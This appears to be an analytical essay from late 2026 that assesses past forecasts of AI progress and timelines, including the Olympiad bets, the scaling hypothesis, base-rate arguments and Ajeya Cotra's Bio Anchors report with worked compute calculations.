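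Training compute kept growing, but more slowly than OpenAI's trend of about 11.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimated that it rose four to five times a year for leading models between 2010 and 2024. Over five years, that is roughly 2,000-fold growth rather than 200,000-fold. Anyone who extrapolated OpenAI's trend in 2018 to estimate when computers would match the brain would have got a date several years too early. But language ability improved greatly with far less compute than the trend predicted, so people who expected scaling to work did better than people who expected compute to keep growing that fast.

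### Dates for human-level AI that have passed

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, guessed in about 2001 that its own AI would overtake people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It never built such an AI. Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, has since disowned much of what he wrote in those years, and MIRI's 2017 statement on timelines was far more cautious.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and paid for some of the first grants in AI safety, told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. Neither prediction had come true by the end of 2025, when the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours.

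In a 2011 blog post, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave 2025 as the most likely single year for human-level AI, with a mean of 2028. The 2025 miss counts little against his forecast, because a forecast spread over several decades may give even the most likely year only a few per cent. Legg must have expected that 2025 would probably be wrong.

A list like this will always make predictions of early arrival look worse than predictions of late arrival. Musk's five years are up, but a 2020 prediction that human-level AI was a century away can't be proved wrong before 2120 unless human-level AI arrives sooner. Evidence that people underestimated the pace of progress has to come from narrower predictions, and those about mathematics are the clearest.

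### Olympiad gold and other mathematics tests

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems each year for the best school pupils in the world. In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event whose odds they would disagree on because of their different views of AI progress. They settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level by the end of 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds, then said 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, but added that he would want to look into it further.

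They differed because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how technology advances. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their discussion that September, Christiano holds that AI will improve fairly smoothly, so that slightly worse systems with slightly smaller effects come before any very powerful one. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained little that was new. Someone who expects breaks in trends should give a sudden success a higher probability.

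In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought this probably wouldn't happen, though Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. His forecast was better, but a two-to-one advantage on a single question is weak evidence for a theory of technological progress.

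Professional forecasters did worse. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks. The median superforecaster expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median AI specialist expected it in 2030. According to the institute's later assessment, the superforecasters gave gold by July 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the specialists gave it 8.6%.

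The institute's assessment doesn't support the 1% that people sometimes quote as the superforecasters' figure. The best-known 1% in the tournament report is their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Their actual forecast was still poor. Yudkowsky gave the outcome about seven times as much probability as they did, and Christiano more than three times as much.

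The forecasters missed on more than the Olympiad. Across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave it 24.6%. They also expected the most expensive training run to cost tens of millions of dollars in 2024 and around $100 million in 2030. While the tournament was under way, OpenAI was finishing GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million to train.

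Jacob Steinhardt, one of the young researchers whose views Karnofsky had relied on in 2016, ran an earlier test of the same kind. In 2021 he paid for forecasts from Hypermind, whose forecasters compete for prize money. One question was about MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. On the last day of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%, so models had made almost all of the progress in one year that the forecasters had expected in four years.

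The forecasters expected a 2022 score of 57.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the actual score was 67.5%. They were too optimistic about a third test, of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The errors varied by area, as they had in 2016, and were largest for language models doing mathematics.

### Have forecasters improved since?

Forecasters who already expected advanced AI soon predicted AI progress in 2025 quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the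 public would care about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which gives later dates for AGI, has repeatedly made forecasts that were too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 on a very hard programming test, and a new OpenAI model exceeded that score soon after the survey closed. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the best AI would end the year with a time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's measure at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when that survey opened. By the time the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

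The panel also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts asked in 2025 gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, about a year into that 15-year period. A strict reader might not credit the AI alone, because Alpöge guided the early work.

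## Which ways of reasoning anticipated language models that improve with scale?

Language models improved between 2018 and 2026 mainly because companies trained larger networks on more data with more compute, and later added a lot of reinforcement learning. Before GPT-3, several people gave reasons to expect AI to advance roughly this way. Most weren't thinking about language in particular, and few gave a date, so their reasons are easier to check than their forecasts.

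### Open Philanthropy's list of open problems

Karnofsky's figure of at least 10% by 2036 came mainly from discussions with technical advisers. They began with a disagreement about how varied the necessary advances would be. Many people he had spoken to assumed that each intellectual task would need its own algorithm, so a machine scientist would need one for reading papers, another for choosing questions and a third for designing experiments. Others suspected that the brain reuses a few algorithms with small changes, and that AI could do the same. Karnofsky thought the evidence from neuroscience and AI fitted either view, although the spread of deep learning from images to speech and games favoured the second.

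Over several months, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt worked on a list of AI's "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that seem important and that people can do, but that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Three more early-career researchers joined them at a meeting in Open Philanthropy's offices, and all six kept refining the list. They also discussed what research might solve each problem.

The list of problems was not especially long. Many seemed likely to share solutions, and further work on deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required a long series of breakthroughs, decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where researchers could already name several difficult steps, some of which were bound to involve slow experiments and regulators. He gave such meat at most a 5% chance of competing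 with ordinary meat within 20 years. For AI, he saw a real possibility that deep learning plus perhaps one to three future advances as broad would be enough. The six researchers' opinions together implied a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI in 20 years.

Karnofsky wrote that he might have given a much lower probability if the list had been longer and more diverse, or if the advisers had been more pessimistic. He also wrote that progress might stall on unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data. Language models learn this way from ordinary text, so the advisers had identified an important obstacle, but Karnofsky did not suggest that predicting text would overcome it.

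He also admitted that his advisers had far better instincts than he did about which abilities would be hard for machines. Creativity had seemed mysterious to him, but he came to understand that a system can produce creative ideas fairly easily once it has a strong model of the problem and a way to evaluate solutions. That view has aged well and fits AI's recent success in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof.

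The obvious weakness is that people can list only the problems they have noticed, and Karnofsky allowed that there might be many others. Researchers who had chosen to work on deep learning were also likely to think well of its prospects. No one can yet say whether "one to three" was the right number of advances. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, might count as one, and the later use of reinforcement learning on language models as another, but neither is clearly as broad as deep learning. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so more advances may be needed.

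### From AlphaGo to other tasks

In 2017, MIRI inferred from AlphaGo that AI would need fewer new ideas than expected to rival people in other areas. MIRI noted that fairly general algorithms with a lot of compute had gone from being unable to beat the weakest Go professionals to dominating the strongest within a few months.

The argument did not extend easily to language. MIRI limited its claim to tasks that are as hard as Go and depend as much on recognising patterns, and writing arguably qualifies. But a Go program can learn which moves work by playing itself millions of times, because every game has a winner, and an essay has no such result to learn from. Language models avoid this problem by training to predict the next word, which the text itself supplies. MIRI was correct that existing methods would meet few obstacles at larger scale, but it did not identify the method that would show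 this. Its researchers also sensibly treated one board game as limited evidence, and raised their estimate of the chance of AGI before 2035 only moderately.

Christiano had made a related case in November 2016, in a blog post called *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He used "prosaic" AGI to mean AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thought, that simple additions such as memory could supply much of the rest, and that some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning could train the whole system.

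Christiano was arguing about what safety researchers should work on. They could start studying large neural networks immediately, but could do little to make a machine safe if its design depended on ideas that didn't exist yet. Someone who gave prosaic AGI only a 20% chance could therefore still accept his conclusion. His argument supports a research plan much better than it supports a forecast, because the plan would have been reasonable even if AI had later stalled for lack of new ideas. The ingredients he described do resemble those of the models of 2026, which learn first by imitating human text and then by trial and reward.

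### The scaling argument

#### Amodei's unpublished document

Amodei came to believe in scaling through experiments. In 2014 he joined a group led by Andrew Ng at the Chinese company Baidu. The group's job was to build the best speech recogniser it could, and it had plenty of data and processors. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that he tried adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and saw very consistent patterns of improvement. At first he assumed this was a fact about speech, but by 2017 he had seen the same thing in the video game Dota and in robotics. Other people regarded robotics as a counterexample because progress there was slow. Amodei thought it was just short of data, and that the same pattern held within the data available.

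Amodei set out the idea in an internal OpenAI document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to Patel in early 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He had argued that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic things: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that stays useful as everything grows, such as predicting text or winning a game. The other two items on his list of seven concerned keeping the calculations numerically stable. The document covered AI in general, including robotics and games, rather than language models specifically.

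The date of Amodei's document is slightly uncertain. He gives 2017, but also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He thought he had mentioned the document to Patel in their 2023 interview, where Patel's first question included the phrase "big blobs of compute". The public therefore seems to have learned of it about five years after he wrote it, when ChatGPT was already famous, and the text does not appear to be public. OpenAI's early memos were not meant for outsiders, and The Information reported that Amodei wrote some of them on computers with no internet connection to keep hackers out.

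Amodei's forecast emerged only after the event, so it would normally deserve little credit, particularly because he runs Anthropic, which benefits from his reputation for foresight. His earlier work is better evidence of what he expected. In May 2018 he and his colleagues published *AI and Compute*, which charted the rapid growth of training runs, and he then helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. It would have made little sense to spend money on those models if he had expected scale to fail.

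He was less certain than the story suggests. He told Patel that when he first saw language models improve with scale in 2019, he thought there was about a 50% chance that scaling would keep working. After GPT-3, he thought such models had already captured the essence of language, and wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making them much larger. He was surprised by how much more there was to gain.

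#### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known public version of the argument, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), appeared a month after GPT-2. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, it argues that simpler methods that can use far more computing eventually overtake programs built on what people know about the problem. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers usually work as if the amount available to them were fixed, because it doesn't change much during a single project. They therefore try to improve their programs by building in more of this knowledge, which helps at first, but the gains level off.

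Sutton's first example was chess, where massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Methods that relied less on human knowledge also proved better in computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should favour search and learning, the two methods that seem able to use unlimited computing.

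"The Bitter Lesson" gives no date for future progress and doesn't mention language models. Sutton chose its four cases with hindsight, and a fair test would include cases where researchers spent much more on computing and gained little. But his advice was about the future, and anyone who followed it in 2019 would have invested in large, general learning systems, which was the right choice.

Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of his own "bitter lesson". In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, he told Patel that they learn to mimic people rather than find out what happens when they act. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also rely on human knowledge, which he had warned against building into AI systems. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

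Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for such learning, and that reinforcement learning had already taken models to Olympiad gold. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to discover facts about the physical world. The proofs of 2026 support Patel about mathematics, but they don't settle the argument about the physical world, where AI is still much weaker.

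#### Two readings of GPT-2

In a series of blog posts in February 2019, Scott Alexander argued that GPT-2 was a significant step towards general intelligence because intelligence, in people too, is largely prediction. He reasoned that a machine that keeps getting better at predicting text must learn more about whatever the text describes, and GPT-2's first attempts at translating and summarising fitted that view. He did not think GPT-2 was anywhere near AGI, and he did not predict when AGI would arrive. (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence is that people conclude* quotes his estimate that GPT-2 was about as good as a human brain running at 5% capacity.

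Other readers noticed the mistakes in the same passages. In GPT-2's most famous sample, scientists discover a herd of unicorns. Sarah Constantin, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), pointed out that these unicorns have four horns, that the name "Ovid's Unicorn" has nothing to do with the distinctive horn it supposedly refers to, and that the animals may descend from a union between a human and a unicorn. People who skim don't notice such errors, so fluent text is a poor test of thought. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, acknowledged that GPT-2 worked remarkably well in many ways but denied that it understood what it wrote.

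Alexander and his critics described GPT-2 accurately but disagreed about whether a larger version would make fewer mistakes. It did, so Alexander better anticipated the next few years. Constantin's warning about skimming was still good advice for anyone judging the next model.

#### Why better prediction might require reasoning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the most detailed argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay describes a network learning to predict text one character at a time, and gives its remaining error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss.

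| What the network has learned | Error per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 bits |
| How common each letter and space is | About 5 bits |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 bits |
| Which words tend to appear together | A little under 3 bits |
| How to write sentences that make sense | About 2 bits |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 bits |
| For comparison, what people achieve | About 0.7 bits |

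A network learning to predict text makes large, easy gains early on. Later gains are tiny because the remaining mistakes are rare. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", but a network that always gets such pronouns right improves its average prediction score by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering whether a character in a story is dead, or following an argument to its conclusion, improves the score even less. Once the network has made the easy gains, only these small ones remain, so if it keeps improving, it must be learning to do some of the things people use reasoning for.

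Gwern had known this argument for years and had never found it convincing. It shows that a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone could build a predictor good enough to be intelligent. The task might require more text than exists, the network might use all its capacity memorising facts, or it might stop improving at a mediocre level.

GPT-3 provided the missing evidence. Earlier in 2020, OpenAI researchers had found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. For GPT-3 and its smaller versions the curve was

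error = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048),

where *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the error is measured per token instead of per character. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of about 1.73. A model with a thousand times as much compute should get down to about 1.24. Every thousandfold increase cuts the error by the same 28%, so the improvement is expensive but doesn't stop. Gwern had expected the curve to flatten by about 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 passed that size with no sign of it.

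The formula predicts average error but not which abilities will appear. Amodei compared predicting average error to forecasting the climate, which is much easier than forecasting the weather on a given day. While working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he could not tell when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. Sometimes the ability seemed to arrive abruptly, although the probability a model gave to the right answer might have been rising for a long time, from one in a million to one in a thousand, before anyone noticed. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would emerge where they did, or who could say what the next model would learn.

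Gwern's essay was written after GPT-3, so it explains that result rather than forecasting it, but its predictions about later models can be checked. Gwern thought it would be possible and useful to spend $10 million to $100 million on training much larger models. Companies did so, and the models got much better. Two years later, Gwern's follow-up *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that the scaling curves still had not bent. It also suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden leap, which was a good guess in May 2022.

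Gwern was much worse at predicting how companies would react. The 2020 essay attributed a strong belief in scaling to OpenAI, which expected a simple network to acquire sophisticated behaviour just by growing. It attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers still had to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, much as the brain has different parts, and then enlarge each one. Gwern expected few organisations to change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race, but by 2022 Google and DeepMind had made scaling a priority. Gwern then predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its popularity pushed them to do so. In a note added in 2025, Gwern called this the most important wrong prediction in the piece.

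Neither essay gives a date for AGI. In 2020 Gwern said only that some decades-old extrapolations of computer power were holding up. Those extrapolations put the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s.

### An unknown number of missing insights

In the 2010s, many people who doubted that AGI was near said it would need fundamental new ideas. Yudkowsky made a more careful version of this claim in a 2017 essay, which MIRI excerpted in its newsletter. He wrote that it is hard to guess how many insights AGI still requires or how long each will take, and added, "After the next breakthrough, we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed." He wanted people to prepare for AGI despite this uncertainty.

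This reasoning makes no prediction about language models. It also gives no date for AGI and no reason to favour a late one. At an average of one major insight every eight years, AGI is about 16 years away if two insights are missing and 160 years away if 20 are. Someone who has no idea how many are missing should spread her probability over both cases and everything between them. To conclude that AGI is a long way off, she needs a further reason to think the number is large, and the Open Philanthropy exercise was an attempt to find out whether it was.

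The best defence of the approach is that new ideas did matter. GPT-3 depended on the transformer, which was only three years old, so a sceptic who said in 2014 that existing networks were not good enough for language may have been right. Gwern and Amodei disagree about this. Gwern thinks the older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, but less efficiently. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that they might have worked, but that some things are very hard for a network to represent if it can't use text from much earlier.

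The argument is also almost impossible to refute, because after any advance someone can say that a further insight is still missing. Specific versions have done badly. Amodei recalled that a few years before 2023 it had been plausible to say that language models would never reason or write programs, and they have since learned to do both. Sutton's current objection, as Patel summarised it, is that they can't learn continuously on the job. That claim is much more useful than saying that some insight is missing, because a future system could prove it wrong.

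### Experts' sense of progress in their own subfields

The economist Robin Hanson preferred to ask researchers about things they knew at first hand. For several years before 2012, he asked AI experts he met how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, so Hanson expected AI to need that long to match people across most subfields.

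This method has much in its favor. A specialist in translation knows how much translation has improved, but has no special knowledge of when machines will run the economy. Asking about the past rather than the future also leaves less room for enthusiasm, and AI researchers had a history of it. The sample was small and informal, but the surveys of the time had serious flaws as well.

The method assumes that each subfield will keep advancing separately at its old speed. Karnofsky described the danger in a 2016 discussion of surveys. If a few approaches turn out to be very general, an average over all researchers will miss this because it gives no extra weight to the people working on those approaches. He also worried that researchers were projecting past progress forward without allowing for the money and people then pouring into the field.

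Language models directly contradicted Hanson's assumption. Translation, summarising and answering questions had been separate specialities with their own methods, and then one kind of model improved at all of them together. Gwern reread old papers in 2022 and found that whole lines of research had more or less died, including work on rewriting text in a different style, which large language models could do when asked. A researcher in that area could have accurately told Hanson that progress had been slow for 20 years and still not have known what was about to happen, because the progress came from outside the area.

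Hanson's approach looks better on physical work. Robots still struggle with household jobs, and progress there has been closer to the gradual pace his experts described. But his forecast covered most subfields, and two centuries now seems far too long for those that deal with text, code and mathematics.

### Base rates from the history of AI research

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated that someone should assign an 8% chance to AGI by 2036 if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had invested and that they had not succeeded. His central estimates were 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, according to Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021).

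A simplified version shows how such a calculation works. Suppose each year of research is an attempt that might succeed, with a fixed but unknown chance. After *n* failures, the probability that the next *m* attempts also fail is

(*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *n* + *m*),

where *b* is larger the more sceptical one was at the start. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 65 failures, and 16 more attempts remained up to the end of 2036.

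1. With *b* = 1, which means thinking success as likely as not in the very first year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 66/82, or about 20%.
2. That starting point is absurdly optimistic. With *b* = 299, which means a 1-in-300 chance in the first year, the result is 1 − 364/380, or about 4%.
3. The field is growing, however. If people put as much effort into AI from 2021 to 2036 as in all the years before, those 16 years are worth 65 attempts, and the chance becomes 1 − 364/429, or about 15%.

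Davidson's 8% lies between the last two results. The third step shows that decades of failure in AI are less discouraging than they look if most of the effort is still to come.

Karnofsky used the report to decide how much evidence someone should demand before believing that AI might arrive soon. If the history of the field alone gives 8%, a 10% forecast doesn't need extraordinary evidence, and a 0.1% forecast needs more justification than a 10% one. This is the best argument for base rates, and it seems right. Base rates also protect against getting carried away by an impressive demonstration.

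In 2016, Karnofsky responded to a cruder historical argument from some critics, who said that AI researchers had raised so many false alarms that nobody should believe the next one. Drawing on Muehlhauser's study of old forecasts, he found a period of excessive optimism before the mid-1970s, and thought he might well have believed those forecasts himself. After that, researchers had been fairly cautious. He thought one early episode of hype was a reason to discount researchers' views somewhat, but not to ignore them.

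A calculation that leaves out how AI works is protected against excitement, but it also gives the same answer whether GPT-3 succeeds or fails. In the simplified version with *b* = 299, six more years without AGI would have reduced the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% at the end of 2020 to under 3% at the end of 2026. During those years, language models went from adding three-digit numbers to performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A base rate is a reasonable starting point when little else is known, but it becomes less useful as other evidence accumulates.

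### Being right about how and being right about when

To predict when advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster who knows that AI improves with scale must also estimate how much compute advanced AI would need and how quickly compute and methods will improve. Open Philanthropy's Bio Anchors report later tried to do this with comparisons to the brain.

People who agree about the mechanism can therefore disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive. Karnofsky took seriously the idea that a few general methods might be enough, and remembers having a median date of 2060. Amodei, one of the advisers who persuaded him, told Patel in early 2026 that he was 90% confident that what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years.

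In the table, the mechanism is the claim that a few general methods would keep improving as people gave them more compute and data.

| Way of reasoning | Right about the mechanism? | Date given | How the date looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's open-problems exercise, 2016 | Largely, and it named learning from unlabelled data as a possible obstacle | At least 10% by 2036 | Open, but the minimum looks safe |
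| Christiano's case for planning on current methods, 2016 | Yes, as a possibility worth preparing for | None | No date to judge |
| MIRI's inference from AlphaGo, 2017 | Yes, though it did not foresee the role of text prediction | AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than MIRI had thought | Open, but the change was in the right direction |
| Amodei's internal document, 2017 or 2018 | Yes, but outsiders could not read it | None that he has described | No date to judge |
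| Sutton's lesson from the history of AI, 2019 | Yes, though he doubts that language models are a good example | None | No date to judge |
| Alexander's reading of GPT-2, 2019 | Yes, and specifically about language | None | No date to judge |
| Gwern's scaling hypothesis, 2020 | Yes, but only after seeing GPT-3 | None | No date to judge |
| An unknown number of missing insights | It took no position | None | No date to judge |
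| Hanson's extrapolation from subfields, 2012 | No, because one method advanced many subfields at once | Two to four centuries | Open, but looks far too late for work with text, code and mathematics |
| Davidson's base rates, 2021 | It took no position | 8% by 2036 | Open, but looks low |

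## Why did calculations based on brain computing power give dates that now look late?

The best-known forecast of transformative AI based on the brain's computing power is Bio Anchors, a report Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. Her median date was about 2050. That could still prove right, but it looks late, mainly because AI developers learned to get much more out of each unit of compute than she assumed.

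### Matching a computer to a brain

The idea is much older than Cotra's report. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and expected human-level AI around the same time. Computers reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) noted in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec forecast the hardware very well, but he expected human-level AI at least 16 years too early.

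Muehlhauser's study of AI timelines listed several newer calculations of this kind from a 2015 post by AI Impacts. By Moravec's method, computing power equal to a human brain's already cost about $3 an hour. Under assumptions from a workshop on copying a brain in software, AI would compete with a person paid $100 an hour at some point between 2027 and 2055. Of two more estimates, one put the key date at around 2019 and the other put it between 2042 and 2087.

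Muehlhauser gave these calculations very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and good algorithms can make up for poor hardware. Computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for years, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and helped others build a home. Some forecasters added an allowance for the difficulty of the software, but every such figure he had seen looked like a guess. The dates agreed quite well with expert surveys, but this was weak support because many of the experts probably knew Moravec's work.

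Cotra changed the method by estimating the compute needed to *train* a human-level system, which is far more than the amount needed to run one. She also included an explicit rate at which better algorithms would reduce the training compute.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI whose many copies would together count as transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains that she focused on compute because it is easy to measure, because more of it had reliably improved AI, and because many successful methods had existed for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them work.

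#### The compute needed with 2020 methods

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would take, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, with a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
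| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
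| None of these | More than any of the anchors | – | 10% |

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so even the lifetime anchor requires some 30,000 times as much.

The "horizon" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. It is very short for predicting the next word but might be years for running a company. Training involves an enormous number of such changes, so a longer horizon means training takes more computation. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

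Cotra also had to use some judgement for the lifetime and evolution anchors. The lifetime calculation first gave about 10²⁷ FLOP, which she thought was far too low, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

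#### The compute a developer can afford

Cotra then made three assumptions about the years after 2025:

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

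Together these three trends determine the growth of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year while all three trends last.

The calculation for the medium-horizon anchor goes roughly as follows:

1. With 2020 methods, training takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Two halvings by 2025 reduce this to 7.5 × 10³³.
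2. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶.
3. The requirement is still about 19 million times too large. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the gap closes in about 18 years, in 2043.

Cotra repeated this for the whole range of possible requirements and got about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance reached 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her median is later than 2043 partly because she put 40% of the weight on requirements above the medium-horizon anchor, and partly because her limit on spending slows growth from the early 2040s.

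When Cotra posted the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to spread the main graphs on social media. One reader replied that the framework was useful even to people who disagreed with her numbers. For example, someone who thought data was the real obstacle could replace her trends with a trend for data.

### How fast effective compute grew

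According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Training compute rose 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as productive each year, a gain of about 200% where Cotra had assumed about 30%.

Small differences in the yearly growth rate of effective compute have large effects over decades. Suppose transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest model had at the start of 2020. The number of years this takes is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

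| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2031 |

The table includes 2.5-fold growth because Alexander's figure of 3.6 for the expected rate looks too high. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5. Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, a successor to Bio Anchors. *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025), which closely matches Alexander's description of the report card, lists expected growth as 2.5-fold and observed growth as about 12-fold. Alexander may have confused the expected rate with the actual growth of training compute, which he also puts at 3.6, or he may have included the faster growth that Cotra expected before 2025.

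On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error with Alexander's figures and about half with those in *Takeoff Speeds Update*. The rest comes from training compute, which also grew faster than the models assumed.

Cotra's forecast of training compute was good up to 2025, though. She had expected 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³, and growth of four to five times a year brings that to between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10 × 10²⁶ after five years. Her cost estimate of $1 billion may have been too high, as *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* argued. A comment under *Takeoff Speeds Update* cites an estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, a very large model of early 2025. But her assumptions implied that algorithms would improve only fourfold in those five years, while tripling every year gives a 243-fold improvement.

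The next table shows roughly when a developer could reach the amount of computation in each anchor. Both columns start from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The first uses Cotra's fourfold gain from algorithms and 2.5-fold yearly growth, and the second uses the 243-fold gain and 10.7-fold yearly growth. Neither includes a limit on spending.

| Anchor | Date at the rates Cotra assumed | Date at the observed rates |
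|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2043 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2037 |

The later dates in the last column are probably too early. *Takeoff Speeds Update* argues that training compute can keep growing at this pace only until about 2030, because each leading company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for its next model. Still, the choice of anchor now seems less important, because the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors give dates 13 years apart at Cotra's rates but only five years apart at the observed ones.

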